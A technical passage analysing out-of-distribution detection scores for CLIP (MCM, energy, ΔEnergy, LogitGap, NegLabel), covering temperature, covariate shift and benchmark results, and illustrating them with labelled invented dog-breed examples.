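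Ming and colleagues use $\tau = 1$ by default. With 100 ImageNet classes as known and plant photos from iNaturalist as unseen, the softmax score at this setting lowered FPR95 by 22.6 percentage points compared with using the largest raw similarity as the score. Raising $\tau$ to 10 gave a similar result because, once the linear approximation holds, a larger $\tau$ shrinks the differences between scores but hardly reorders the images.

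They also prove that softmax produces no more false positives than the raw maximum if $\tau$ exceeds a bound and unseen images match the listed classes fairly evenly. For the 100-class test they estimate the bound at 0.65, so $\tau = 1$ would qualify. But this estimate uses a detection threshold rounded to 0.011, and the values that round to 0.011 give bounds from about 0.46 to 1.25, so the measured improvement is better evidence here than the theorem.

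The large-temperature formula also shows how MCM relates to other scores. ODIN, an older method for ordinary classifiers, applies softmax at a high temperature, and *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that later work traced its success to recovering the raw logits. LogitGap averages the best match's lead over the other classes. When that average includes every class, LogitGap is the large-temperature limit of MCM. In the LogitGap paper, leaving out the worst-matching classes improved results, and FPR95 was lowest when the average covered roughly the top 20% to 50% of classes ranked by match.

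That paper also includes a theorem that LogitGap has no more false positives than MCM when the temperature $\tau$ is above $2(K-1)$, which is 1,998 for ImageNet. At such temperatures, the all-class LogitGap and MCM rank images almost identically, so the theorem can't explain the measured gains.

Energy needs a small temperature much more than MCM does. For large $\tau$,

$$-E(x) \approx \log K + \frac{\bar{s}}{\tau}$$

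which ranks images by their average similarity to the list, and that average can point the wrong way. For ViT-B/16, the LogitGap paper reports average logits (similarities multiplied by 100) for ImageNet and three sets of unseen classes:

| Images | Best match | Average of the other classes | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (known) | 30.82 | 17.32 | 13.50 |
| iNaturalist | 26.48 | 17.89 | 8.59 |
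| SUN (scenes) | 26.71 | 17.90 | 8.81 |
| Textures | 28.72 | 18.94 | 9.78 |

The unseen images match the list slightly better on average than the known ones, so an energy score that used MCM's default of $\tau = 1$ would tend to rank unseen images above known ones. Ordinary classifiers show the same pattern, consistent with Liu and colleagues' finding that energy separated images less well as they raised $T$ from 1 towards 1,000.

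Recent papers don't agree on one temperature. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Medical Vision-Language Models* (2025) treats the right value for MCM as dependent on the dataset. *ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) sets $\tau$ to a tenth of each model's pretraining value, which would be 0.001 for the original CLIP. Scores labelled "MCM" in different papers may therefore rank the same images differently.

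### Subtracting a constant from every similarity

Suppose a change of appearance lowers all K similarities by the same amount $c$. The probability of class $j$ becomes

$$\frac{e^{(s_j - c)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{(s_k - c)/\tau}} = \frac{e^{-c/\tau}\, e^{s_j/\tau}}{e^{-c/\tau}\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}} = \frac{e^{s_j/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}}$$

so softmax, and MCM with it, stays exactly the same. The energy becomes

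$$-\log \sum_k e^{(s_k - c)/\tau} = -\log\left(e^{-c/\tau} \sum_k e^{s_k/\tau}\right) = E(x) + \frac{c}{\tau}$$

so it rises by $c/\tau$. The maximum logit falls by the same amount. At $\tau = 0.01$, a drop of 0.04 in every similarity costs an image 4 points of negative energy. For comparison, the average best match of ImageNet photos in the table is only 4.34 points above that of the iNaturalist plants.

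There is a plausible reason for all the similarities to fall together. Let $u$ be the normalised image vector, $v_j$ the normalised text vector for class $j$, and $m$ the average of the $v_j$. Then

$$s_j = u \cdot v_j = u \cdot m + u \cdot (v_j - m)$$

The term $u \cdot m$ is the same for every class. It measures how well the image fits what the prompts have in common. If they all begin "a photo of a", a pencil sketch may well fit that part worse than a photo does. Energy depends on both terms, while softmax depends only on the second, which separates the classes.

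Unlike the training of an ordinary classifier, CLIP's training partly constrains the shared term. It compares each image with the other captions in the batch and each caption with the other images, so if an image had uniformly low similarities, its own caption would match other images better. But the caption of a sketch often mentions that it is a sketch, so training doesn't require the sketch to match "a photo of a boxer" as strongly as a photo does.

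The shared term can also rise, as it does for the textures in the table, which match the other classes 1.62 points better than ImageNet photos do. As a result, their best match is only 2.10 points below that of the known images, but their lead over the other classes is 3.72 points smaller. A score that cancels the shared term uses the larger of these two differences. When Ming and colleagues tested with all of ImageNet as known, MCM's AUROC against textures was 86.11%, compared with 71.68% for the raw maximum.

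The LogitGap paper treats this cancellation as a flaw of softmax. In its example, the three-class logit vectors (0.56, −0.98, −0.98) and (0.98, −0.63, −0.50) both get a top probability of 0.70 despite their different magnitudes. Most of the difference between them is a common upward shift of about 0.4. Energy separates the two, with scores of 0.92 and 1.34. LogitGap doesn't, with scores of 1.540 and 1.543, because like softmax it depends only on the differences between logits. Discarding the common shift can lose information or remove noise, depending on what caused the shift.

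Real changes in appearance do more than lower every similarity by a constant. Adaloglou and colleagues tested MCM with a much larger CLIP model (ViT-H), keeping the same six sets of unseen classes and changing the known images. Average AUROC was 92.46% for ordinary ImageNet photos, 89.13% for sketches, 83.66% for the renditions in ImageNet-R and 76.24% for the corrupted images in ImageNet-C. If the shift had only lowered all of an image's similarities by the same amount, and the classes were equally represented, MCM would have scored about the same on all four. Blur and noise apparently also reduce the best match's lead over the other classes, and choosing between energy and softmax cannot restore it.

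### Four images at τ = 0.01

An invented example shows how the scores fail in different ways. The labels are four dog breeds: boxer, husky, beagle and pug. Each row lists the similarities from highest to lowest, so the best-matching breed can differ between rows.

| Image | Similarities | Negative energy | MCM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a boxer (ID) | 0.30, 0.25, 0.22, 0.20 | 30.01 | 0.993 |
| Sketch of a boxer (covariate-shifted) | 0.26, 0.22, 0.20, 0.18 | 26.02 | 0.979 |
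| Photo of a fox (unseen class, ambiguous) | 0.27, 0.265, 0.24, 0.22 | 27.51 | 0.601 |
| Photo of a wolf (unseen class, resembles a husky) | 0.28, 0.22, 0.20, 0.19 | 28.00 | 0.997 |

The highest similarity scores for the boxer, fox and wolf photos are consistent with the measured averages for known and unseen images. The 0.26 for the sketch is an assumption.

The sketch has the lowest negative energy of all the images. A threshold of 29 correctly rejects the fox and the wolf but also rejects the sketch, and any threshold low enough to accept the sketch accepts every image. The sketch scores lower than the boxer photo almost entirely because its image-text similarities are generally lower. Lowering each of the photo's similarities by 0.04 would reduce its negative energy to 26.01.

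MCM correctly scores the sketch above the fox, since the sketch clearly matches one breed best while the fox is split between two. It fails on the wolf, whose best match leads the runner-up by 0.06, which gives it an even higher score than the boxer photo. Softmax doesn't account for the fact that a husky photo would probably have had a similarity to "husky" above 0.28.

If the boxer photo and the sketch both count as images to accept, each score has an AUROC of 50%, because it ranks the accepted image above the unseen one in two of the four pairs. Energy ranks the photo above both unseen images and the sketch below both. MCM ranks the photo and the sketch above the fox but below the wolf.

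Combining the scores wouldn't help with the wolf, which has a higher best match than the sketch (0.28 against 0.26), a larger lead over the runner-up (0.06 against 0.04) and a larger lead over the average. Any score that increases with these quantities will rank the wolf above the sketch, however it weights them. The detector needs further information, such as how well the image matches labels that aren't on the list.

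### When the absolute strength of a match helps

Energy and the maximum logit work better than MCM when an unseen image matches every class poorly but one less poorly than the others. A photo of wallpaper might have similarities of 0.18, 0.13, 0.12 and 0.11 with the four breeds. Its MCM score at $\tau = 0.01$ is 0.990, higher than the boxer sketch's, while its negative energy is 18.01, far lower than that of any image in the table.

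The raw maximum similarity seems most likely to match or beat MCM when the label list is narrow and the unseen images are very different. With pet breeds as the known data and plants, scenes and textures as the unseen data, Ming and colleagues found an FPR95 of 0.14% for the raw maximum and 1.70% for MCM. The two were practically equal on car models. With all of ImageNet as the known data, the raw maximum did far worse, at 69.08% compared with 42.74% for MCM. One likely reason is that a list of a thousand varied classes nearly always contains something that fits an unseen image fairly well, so the image's best match is no longer unusually weak.

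Energy, which measures absolute strength, also works better than softmax probability after supervised training. When Ming and colleagues trained a linear classifier on CLIP's frozen image features, energy reached an average AUROC of 92.26%, compared with 82.04% for the largest softmax probability. MCM, which used the same model without the extra training, reached 90.77%. They attribute the reversal to the training loss. Supervised training penalises similar logits across classes, so its softmax probabilities are already extreme and often overconfident, whereas CLIP's raw similarities lie close together, so magnifying their differences helps. A result from one kind of classifier is therefore weak evidence for which score to use with the other.

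Even with a larger CLIP model, neither MCM nor the maximum logit is better on every dataset. In the ViT-H tests by Adaloglou and colleagues, MCM averaged an AUROC of 92.46% and an FPR95 of 35.22% over the six unseen sets, while the maximum logit averaged 89.65% and 45.17%. The exception was ImageNet-OOD, where the maximum logit was ahead on both measures, as it was with the smaller ViT-B/16 in the LogitGap paper. ImageNet-OOD's images come from the larger collection that includes ImageNet, a choice meant to keep covariate shift small. Absolute match strength ought to be more reliable when known and unseen images look alike in style, which would explain the result. However, the evidence for this is thin, because ImageNet-O comes from the same collection and MCM had the higher AUROC on it with both models.

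Absolute scores also don't carry over between models. The average best-match score for ImageNet photos is 30.82 with ViT-B/16 but 25.76 with the larger ViT-L/14, which is lower than ViT-B/16's average for iNaturalist plants. An energy threshold set for ViT-B/16 would therefore reject a large share of ordinary photos if used with ViT-L/14, even though ViT-L/14 is the better classifier.

Energy or the maximum logit at a small temperature can be a sensible choice for a user who expects only ordinary photos, particularly with a narrow label list. If the detector should also accept sketches or images from new cameras, MCM is the safer score, because it is at least unaffected when all the matches weaken equally. Two later approaches also use energies. One is ΔEnergy, the rise in energy when the best match is removed, which Zhu and colleagues compare with MCM and plain energy. The other uses negative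 labels to subtract one energy from another, which cancels any change common to all the labels.

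## Scores based on the change in energy when the best match is removed

ΔEnergy, which Zhu and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, measures how much the energy rises when an image's match with its best-matching label is removed. Their conference poster says they were motivated by the heavy overlap between CLIP's energies for known and unseen classes. They expected removing the best match to change the energy a lot for an image of a known class, and less for an image without a good match.

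### Computing ΔEnergy

The method needs only CLIP's K similarities and two settings, the temperature $\tau$ and a small whole number $c$. Zhu and colleagues use $\tau = 0.01$ and $c = 2$. The steps are:

1. Compute the ordinary energy, $E_0 = -\log \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$.
2. Find the $c$ labels with the highest similarities.
3. Set the similarity of one of these labels to zero, leave all the others as they are, and compute the energy again. Restore the similarity and do the same for the next label.
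4. Average the $c$ new energies to get $E_1$. The score is $E_1 - E_0$.

In the invented example, the boxer photo's similarities with four breeds are 0.30, 0.25, 0.22 and 0.20, and its energy is −30.007. Setting the 0.30 to zero raises the energy by 4.95, to −25.055. Setting the 0.25 to zero instead raises it by only 0.007, because the boxer label still accounts for nearly all of the sum. The average of the two rises is 2.48.

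Zhu and colleagues say they use the top $c$ similarities, rather than only the top one, to enlarge the energy change for known classes. The averaging has the opposite effect, because removing the second-best label can never raise the energy by more than removing the best one. The score for $c = 2$ is therefore at most the score for $c = 1$, and for the boxer photo it is about half. If $c = 2$ works better, it must be because it ranks the images differently.

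### How close it is to softmax

Write $Z = \sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}$ for the sum of exponentials, so that $E_0 = -\log Z$, and $p_{(j)}$ for the $j$-th largest softmax probability at the same temperature. Setting the $j$-th best similarity to zero removes $e^{s_{(j)}/\tau} = p_{(j)}Z$ from the sum and puts $e^0 = 1$ in its place. The energy therefore rises by

$$\log Z - \log\left(Z - p_{(j)}Z + 1\right) = -\log\left(1 - p_{(j)} + \frac{1}{Z}\right)$$

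and with $c = 1$ the whole score is

$$\Delta\text{Energy} = -\log\left(1 - p_{(1)} + \frac{1}{Z}\right)$$

The $1/Z$ term comes from the zeroed label and is negligible at $\tau = 0.01$. The zeroed label adds 1 to the sum of exponentials, while a single other class with a similarity of 0.173, the average for ImageNet photos with ViT-B/16, adds about 33 million. Dropping the term leaves $-\log(1 - p_{(1)})$, which rises with the top probability. At $\tau = 0.01$, ΔEnergy with $c = 1$ therefore ranks images in the same order as the largest softmax probability. AUROC and FPR95 depend only on this order, so both scores should get the same results.

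Like softmax, ΔEnergy at this temperature is practically unaffected when all similarities drop by the same amount, because both energies then rise equally.

With $c = 2$, the score is the average of $-\log(1 - p_{(1)})$ and $-\log(1 - p_{(2)})$, again leaving out $1/Z$. The second-best match's probability can't exceed one half, so its term adds at most 0.35 to the average, while the best match's term has no practical limit. When CLIP is confident, the second-best match's probability is close to zero, so the ranking is again the same as softmax's.

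The second-best label can affect how ambiguous images are ranked. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.60 and 0.39 for its two best labels, and another has 0.62 and 0.05, with the rest spread over many labels. Softmax ranks the second image higher. ΔEnergy with $c = 2$ scores them 0.71 and 0.51, reversing the order. With a label list like ImageNet's, this reversal could well be an improvement, because a photo of a known breed often splits its probability between two breeds that look alike, whereas an unseen object may match many labels weakly.

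The change isn't always large enough to help. In the earlier example with "boxer" and "bullmastiff" both on the list, softmax at $\tau = 0.01$ wrongly ranked an unseen image (0.83) above a boxer photo (0.73). ΔEnergy with $c = 2$ gives 0.95 and 0.81, so the order is still wrong, although the difference of 0.14 is smaller than the 0.46 with $c = 1$.

For the four invented images, the two scores at $\tau = 0.01$ are:

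| Image | ΔEnergy (c = 2) | Largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a boxer (ID) | 2.48 | 0.993 |
| Sketch of a boxer (covariate-shifted) | 1.95 | 0.979 |
| Photo of a fox (unseen class, ambiguous) | 0.69 | 0.601 |
| Photo of a wolf (unseen class, resembles a husky) | 2.92 | 0.997 |

The order is the same in both columns. Unlike plain energy, ΔEnergy correctly scores the sketch well above the fox. It scores the wolf highest. Its AUROC for known against unseen is 50%, the same as for softmax.

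All of this depends on the small temperature. When $\tau$ is large, the exponentials are all close to 1, and setting a similarity to zero is no longer nearly the same as deleting the label. With $c = 1$ the score becomes approximately

$$\Delta\text{Energy} \approx \frac{s_{(1)}}{K\tau}$$

which ranks images by their raw best match, with no protection against a common drop. At $\tau = 1$ the boxer photo scores 0.0710, the wolf 0.0668, the fox 0.0623 and the sketch 0.0617, so the sketch is last again. MCM at $\tau = 1$ still ranks the sketch above the fox. Zhu and colleagues test several values of $c$ but only one temperature, and someone who used ΔEnergy with MCM's usual temperature would lose the main advantage it has over energy.

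### What the theorems establish

Zhu and colleagues support the score with two theorems. According to one, if an image of an unseen class has a weaker best match than an image of a known class, ΔEnergy scores the known image higher, and the gap between the two scores is larger than with MCM.

The proof also assumes that the exponentials of the other $K-1$ similarities add up to roughly the same total, $b$, for both images. Under this assumption, ΔEnergy with $c = 1$ is

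$$\log \frac{e^{s_{(1)}/\tau} + b}{1 + b}$$

which grows with the best match. But with $b$ fixed, so do the maximum logit, the negative energy and MCM. All four scores rank the pair correctly, so this part of the theorem gives no reason to prefer any of them.

The claim about the gap is true under the same assumptions. As $s_{(1)}$ rises, ΔEnergy grows at the rate $p_{(1)}/\tau$ and MCM at the slower rate $p_{(1)}(1-p_{(1)})/\tau$. But a wider gap doesn't improve detection. Multiplying every MCM score by 100 would widen all the gaps and leave AUROC and FPR95 unchanged. ΔEnergy also widens the gap between images that are ranked in the wrong order. For example, softmax scores the wolf 0.004 above the boxer photo, and ΔEnergy scores it 0.44 above.

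The theorem's first assumption, that the known image has the stronger best match, holds on average for ordinary photos but may fail for covariate-shifted ones. In the example, the sketch's best match (0.26) is weaker than the fox's (0.27), so the theorem doesn't apply to that pair. ΔEnergy still gets the pair right because the second assumption fails too. The fox's other exponentials add up to about 85 times the sketch's, which lowers the fox's top probability.

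Measurements suggest that the second assumption often fails in this helpful direction. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports that, for CLIP ViT-L/14, the average logit of all classes except the best match was 11.19 for ImageNet photos, 11.65 for iNaturalist images and 13.18 for textures. If the extra 1.99 for textures applied equally to every class, their $b$ would be about seven times as large as for ImageNet photos. These averages don't support treating $b$ as equal, but they can't establish that it differs, because at $\tau = 0.01$ the few classes that score closest to the best match make up most of $b$.

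For long label lists, the appendix adds an approximation that requires the best match's exponential to be much smaller than $b$. At the temperature used in the experiments, this condition fails for any image whose top CLIP probability is above one half, because the best match's exponential is then larger than all the others combined.

The other theorem states that, at the same temperature and threshold, ΔEnergy accepts no more unseen images (false positives) than MCM, provided that an image's highest similarity is at most $\tau \ln 2$. This limit is 0.0069 at $\tau = 0.01$. With ViT-B/16, the highest similarity averages 0.308 for ImageNet photos and 0.265 for iNaturalist images, about 40 times the limit.

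At this temperature the inequality is reversed. Since $-\log(1-p)$ is always larger than $p$, ΔEnergy with $c = 1$ gives practically every image a higher score than MCM does, so at the same threshold it accepts at least as many unseen images. The same happens with $c = 2$ for the fox, which a threshold of 0.65 accepts under ΔEnergy (0.69) but rejects under MCM (0.60).

At $\tau = 1$ the limit would be 0.69, which CLIP's similarities satisfy, but the shared threshold still makes the comparison uninformative. The proof shows that ΔEnergy gives each such image a lower score than MCM, whether the image is known or unseen, so fewer known images pass the threshold too. Halving every MCM score would satisfy the same theorem. FPR95 avoids the problem by setting a separate threshold for each score, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

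### ImageNet with both kinds of shift

The experiments are better evidence than the theorems. In the main test, Setup-I, Zhu and colleagues randomly chose 40% of ImageNet's classes as known and treated the rest as unseen. The covariate-shifted images came from ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-V2, restricted to the known classes. The model was CLIP ViT-B/16 without fine-tuning. MSP stands for maximum softmax probability, and each cell gives AUROC, then FPR95.

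| Score | ID against unseen | Covariate-shifted against unseen |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 76.94 / 76.72 | 67.21 / 83.94 |
| Maximum logit | 80.28 / 69.12 | 70.52 / 79.80 |
| MCM | 85.81 / 53.34 | 75.66 / 70.30 |
| MSP | 85.64 / 51.72 | 78.64 / 69.20 |
| ODIN | 85.61 / 51.71 | 77.10 / 61.25 |
| ΔEnergy (c = 1) | 86.46 / 49.60 | 78.49 / 66.54 |
| ΔEnergy (c = 2) | 87.10 / 46.40 | 78.68 / 67.16 |

ΔEnergy's AUROC is 10.16 points higher than plain energy's on ordinary photos and 11.47 points higher on shifted ones, so most of the improvement is present without any change of appearance. In theory, ΔEnergy should cope better with sketches because it cancels a common drop in similarity, but this can explain only a small part of the improvement in this test. Plain energy probably does worse mainly because it adds up weak matches with a thousand varied classes, which already hurt it on ordinary ImageNet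 photos.

On shifted images, ΔEnergy's AUROC is only 0.04 points higher than MSP's, far less than the spread of 0.57 that Zhu and colleagues report for their own result. Its FPR95 is about two points lower than MSP's. ODIN's FPR95 is lower still, at 61.25% compared with 67.16% for ΔEnergy, although its AUROC is worse. Of the methods in this table, ODIN would be the best choice for a threshold that accepts 95% of shifted images.

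None of these scores would make a good detector for shifted images. A ΔEnergy threshold that accepts 95% of shifted images from known classes also accepts two out of three images from unseen classes. Every score in the table, including the softmax-based ones that a common drop can't affect, loses at least seven points of AUROC when the known images change from ordinary photos to shifted ones. Some methods outside the table lose more. The AUROC of CLIPN, which trains an extra text encoder to represent what an image does not show, falls from 81.44% to 64.64%.

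In their abstract, Zhu and colleagues claim an improvement of 10% to 25% in AUROC over recent approaches. The lower end fits the zero-shot comparison with CLIPN and with methods that add labels for unseen classes. The upper end fits only the comparison between fine-tuned models, not the advantage over a well-chosen softmax score.

### What c and the temperature contribute

The row for $c = 1$ shows how much of the gain over MCM comes from the runner-up term. With $c = 1$, ΔEnergy ranks images exactly as softmax does at $\tau = 0.01$, and it leads MCM by 2.83 points on shifted images. Adding the runner-up term, with $c = 2$, raises the lead by 0.19 to 3.02 points. On ordinary photos, the lead with $c = 2$ is 1.29 points, and half of that comes from the runner-up term.

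Increasing $c$ from 1 to 2 lowered FPR95 on ordinary photos from 49.60% to 46.40% but raised it on shifted images from 66.54% to 67.16%. Performance worsened steadily at higher values, and at $c = 6$ the AUROC was 85.69% on ordinary photos and 77.50% on shifted images. Zhu and colleagues chose $c = 2$ from these same comparisons, so its reported results may be slightly optimistic.

The table lists MSP and MCM in separate rows, although both names refer to the largest softmax probability. The LogitGap paper treats their computation as equivalent and analyses only one of them, yet their AUROC differs by almost three points on shifted images. Since the formula is the same, the most likely explanation is that they use different temperatures, but Zhu and colleagues don't state the temperature for either row.

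The paper's MCM figures on the standard ImageNet benchmark match those Ming and colleagues published using $\tau = 1$, so its MCM rows probably use that temperature throughout. If MSP used $\tau = 0.01$, its results should be identical to those of ΔEnergy with $c = 1$. The two are close on shifted images (78.64% and 78.49%) but 0.82 points apart on ordinary photos, so something else must differ as well, perhaps the prompts or the random split of the classes.

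The MSP label may not mean the same thing throughout the paper. On a set of harder ImageNet splits, the MSP row averages an AUROC of 77.02%, more than 20 points below ΔEnergy, although the two nearly tied on shifted images in Setup-I. It is unclear how the MSP rows differ. A fair test would compare ΔEnergy with softmax at $\tau = 0.01$ on the same images, and the row for $c = 1$ comes closest to this.

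### Short label lists

A second set of tests (Setup-II) uses much shorter label lists. PACS has seven classes, each shown in photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches, and VLCS has five classes in photos from four collections. For unseen classes, Zhu and colleagues used textures (DTD), dishes (Food101) and assorted objects (Caltech101), after removing any class on the known list. The AUROC columns below show averages over the three unseen sets, and the last column shows the average FPR95 over all six combinations of known and unseen sets.

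| Score | PACS, AUROC | VLCS, AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 88.3 | 64.8 | 61.5 |
| Maximum logit | 92.1 | 73.0 | 53.3 |
| MSP | 97.5 | 89.0 | 29.1 |
| MCM | 98.4 | 88.7 | 27.2 |
| ODIN | 98.6 | 87.1 | 17.9 |
| ΔEnergy | 97.8 | 89.6 | 25.9 |

ΔEnergy had the highest AUROC averaged over both datasets, at 93.7% compared with 93.5% for MCM. MCM did better on PACS and ΔEnergy on VLCS. ODIN again had the lowest FPR95 by a clear margin. For VLCS against Food101, the paper gives two different FPR95 figures for the same zero-shot version of ΔEnergy, 31.9% and 29.7%, so differences of a point or two in the average are weak evidence that one method is better.

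Energy did little better than chance (50%) on VLCS, with an AUROC of 53.3% against Caltech101 and 55.3% against textures. The maximum logit was also well behind MCM on both datasets. This qualifies the good result that Ming and colleagues got for the raw best match using ordinary photos and a short list of pet breeds. Here the lists are even shorter, but the known images vary in style or come from several sources.

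Zhu and colleagues' harder ImageNet splits are a useful contrast because they combine fairly short label lists with ordinary photos. One split has all 116 dog breeds as known classes and non-animals as unseen classes, and another has 30 hunting-dog breeds as known and other four-legged animals as unseen. Over four such splits, the average AUROC was 97.37% for ΔEnergy, 97.06% for the maximum logit, 97.02% for energy and 93.77% for MCM. Energy and the maximum logit were almost as good as ΔEnergy here, as one would expect if absolute match strength is useful until the appearance of the known classes starts to vary. However, the other datasets differ in too many ways for this comparison to isolate the effect of covariate shift.

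The hunting-dog split is also the paper's closest match to the wolf problem. On it, ΔEnergy reached 99.00% with an FPR95 of 5.16%, compared with 98.18% and 8.40% for energy, and 88.10% and 56.40% for MCM. Evidently most of the other animals did not resemble one hunting dog much more than the rest, unlike the invented wolf, which closely resembles a husky. These figures are averages over 55 classes, so the detector could still accept a few of those classes nearly every time.

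On the standard benchmark, where all ImageNet classes are known and plants, scenes and textures are unseen, Zhu and colleagues report ΔEnergy only in combination with CSP, a method that adds labels for unseen classes. They compute ΔEnergy once with the known labels and once with the added ones, and subtract. This raised CSP's average AUROC from 95.76% to 95.83% and lowered its FPR95 from 17.51% to 16.22%, though AUROC fell slightly on both scene datasets. They acknowledge that the gains are smaller than on the harder tests, and suggest that amplifying the difference between known and unseen images matters less when that difference is already large. Based on the algebra, a simpler explanation may be that amplification never mattered and that temperature makes less difference when the images are easy to tell apart.

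ΔEnergy costs almost nothing to compute. In the paper's timing test it took 18 seconds where MCM took 17, with the same memory.

### LogitGap: the lead over the average competitor

LogitGap also compares the best match with the rest, but it does so without exponentials. With the similarities in descending order, the LogitGap paper defines the score as

$$S_{\text{LogitGap}} = s_{(1)} - \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=2}^{N} s_{(j)}$$

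where $N$ sets how many of the best-matching classes enter the calculation.

LogitGap differs from ΔEnergy at $\tau = 0.01$ mainly in giving all $N-1$ competitors equal weight. In ΔEnergy, the nearest competitor usually decides the score because exponentials at that temperature greatly magnify small differences. LogitGap therefore works better when two known classes look alike. In the boxer and bullmastiff example, with all four classes included, LogitGap gives the boxer photo 0.077 and the unseen image 0.030, so it ranks them correctly and ΔEnergy doesn't.

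On the four invented images, LogitGap gives the boxer photo and the wolf 0.077 each, the sketch 0.060 and the fox 0.028. The AUROC rises from 50% to 62.5% because the photo now ties with the wolf instead of scoring below it. The sketch still scores below the wolf.

The paper offers an explanation for why unseen images tend to have stronger matches with the classes that CLIP doesn't predict. It models a classifier with two known classes and assumes that the features of an unseen image are a blend of the two classes' features plus random noise. On average, such a blend matches the class that isn't predicted better than a pure example of the predicted class does. The assumption seems reasonable for an animal that looks like a cross between two listed breeds, but less convincing for a texture, which needn't lie between any of the listed classes.

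The paper sets $N$ to a fixed share of the list, 20% for long lists and 50% for short ones. It also describes an adaptive rule that needs about 100 photos of known classes. The rule mixes the features of photos from different classes and adds noise to produce stand-ins for unseen images, then uses the $N$ for which the average LogitGap differs most between the real photos and the stand-ins. For ImageNet, the rule gives $N = 88$ instead of 200, but the average AUROC is similar, at 79.41% compared with 79.23% for the fixed share.

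The zero-shot results below are AUROC and FPR95 for CLIP ViT-B/16 with the fixed share. ImageNet-100 is a random sample of 100 classes. ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 are small sets with related classes, such as dogs in one and wolves in the other.

| Known / unseen | MCM | Maximum logit | LogitGap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet / average of three sets | 77.15 / 78.83 | 76.96 / 77.47 | 79.23 / 75.18 |
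| ImageNet-100 / average of three sets | 90.35 / 49.94 | 90.10 / 46.68 | 91.44 / 44.16 |
| ImageNet-10 / ImageNet-20 | 98.88 / 6.40 | 98.54 / 8.40 | 99.05 / 3.80 |
| ImageNet-20 / ImageNet-10 | 97.17 / 22.60 | 97.25 / 20.20 | 98.14 / 14.00 |

LogitGap was best in every row, with a modest lead in AUROC and sometimes a much larger one in FPR95. MCM with its usual $\tau = 1$ is nearly equivalent to LogitGap with all classes included, so if the baseline used that setting, most of the gain must come from ignoring the worst-matching classes. The exact form of the gap seems to matter less. The researchers also tried exponential, square and square-root versions on ImageNet, and average AUROC stayed between 79.41% and 79.77%.

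These tests use only ordinary photos as known images, so they don't measure performance on sketches. In the paper's covariate-shift test, where shifted images count as ones to reject, adding LogitGap to CoOp, another fine-tuning method, had mixed results. With one photo per class, it lowered the AUROC for separating ImageNet photos from renditions from 72.44% to 71.14%, but raised it for sketches from 67.21% to 68.37% and for ImageNet-A from 77.40% to 79.77%.

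LogitGap lacks the comparison that matters most for telling the two shifts apart, covariate-shifted images against unseen classes, and neither paper tests the other's score. LogitGap handles lookalike classes better, which would help with ImageNet's long list of classes. But it is closely related to MCM at a large temperature, and in Setup-I MCM was about three points below the small-temperature scores on shifted images. Running LogitGap on Setup-I would show which effect is larger.

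## Scores that add labels outside the known classes

In the invented example, every score computed from the dog breeds alone failed on the wolf, because the wolf matched "husky" better than the sketched boxer matched "boxer". Adding "wolf" as a label to reject would solve this case, but a user rarely knows in advance which unseen classes will turn up. In 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan gave CLIP the names of the unseen test classes, which, as Adaloglou and colleagues note, makes the task much easier. *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adds thousands of dictionary words instead. Most later work on added labels builds on this method, called NegLabel.

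### An energy difference

A negative label is one that should match images outside the known classes. Let $\Sigma_{pos}$ be the sum of $e^{s_j/\tau}$ over the known labels and $\Sigma_{neg}$ the same sum over the negative labels. The score is the share of the softmax probability that goes to the known labels as a group:

$$S = \frac{\Sigma_{pos}}{\Sigma_{pos} + \Sigma_{neg}}$$

Each sum has an energy, $E_{pos} = -\log \Sigma_{pos}$ and $E_{neg} = -\log \Sigma_{neg}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $\Sigma_{pos}$ gives

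$$S = \frac{1}{1 + \Sigma_{neg}/\Sigma_{pos}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(E_{neg} - E_{pos})}}$$

which is the logistic function of $E_{neg} - E_{pos}$. The logistic function always rises, so ranking images by $S$ is the same as ranking them by this energy difference. If a change of appearance lowers every similarity by $c$, both energies rise by $c/\tau$ and the difference stays the same.

Softmax over the known labels gives the same protection, so the cancellation alone is no reason to add labels. The table below shows the four invented images with either "teapot" or "wolf" as the only negative label, at $\tau = 0.01$. We assume the sketch matches "teapot" 0.04 less well than the photos do, in line with its weaker match to the dog breeds.

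| Image | Similarity to "teapot" | Energy difference | Similarity to "wolf" | Energy difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of a boxer | 0.12 | 18.0 | 0.21 | 9.0 |
| Sketch of a boxer | 0.08 | 18.0 | 0.18 | 8.0 |
| Photo of a fox | 0.12 | 15.5 | 0.25 | 2.5 |
| Photo of a wolf | 0.12 | 16.0 | 0.31 | −3.0 |

Even the label "teapot" helps somewhat. It fits none of the images, but its match with the sketch reflects how weakly the sketch matches labels in general, so the sketch now scores as high as the boxer photo. The wolf ranks below them only because it matches "husky" at 0.28, while the boxer photo matches "boxer" at 0.30. If the wolf matched "husky" at 0.31, it would score highest.

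The wolf photo is more similar to the negative label "wolf" than to any of the breeds, so its score falls to about 0.05 even though it looks like a husky. When an image from outside the known classes matches a known label as well as a real member of that class would, its score falls below one half only if a negative label matches it even better, or if a large number match it weakly. Ten thousand negative labels at a similarity of 0.19 add up to as much as a single one at 0.28, but weak matches can lower the scores of known images too.

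The score also differs from MCM in its numerator, which adds up all the known labels. An image of a boxer that matches "boxer" and "bullmastiff" equally well gets at most 0.5 from MCM but can still get close to 1 with this score. Jiang and colleagues expect this to help under covariate shift, when CLIP confuses similar classes more often. It is a drawback for failure detection, because the score hardly reflects whether the classifier picked the right breed.

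### How NegLabel chooses its words

NegLabel needs only the label list, CLIP and a dictionary. It takes the nouns and adjectives in WordNet as candidates and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity between each candidate's text vector and that of every known label.
2. Give each candidate a distance from the list as a whole. This is the 5th percentile of its distances to the known labels, which ignores the closest 5% of them so that one odd label can't exclude a useful word.
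3. Keep the 10,000 most distant candidates as negative labels.
4. Divide them into 100 groups, compute $S$ for each group at $\tau = 0.01$, and average the results.

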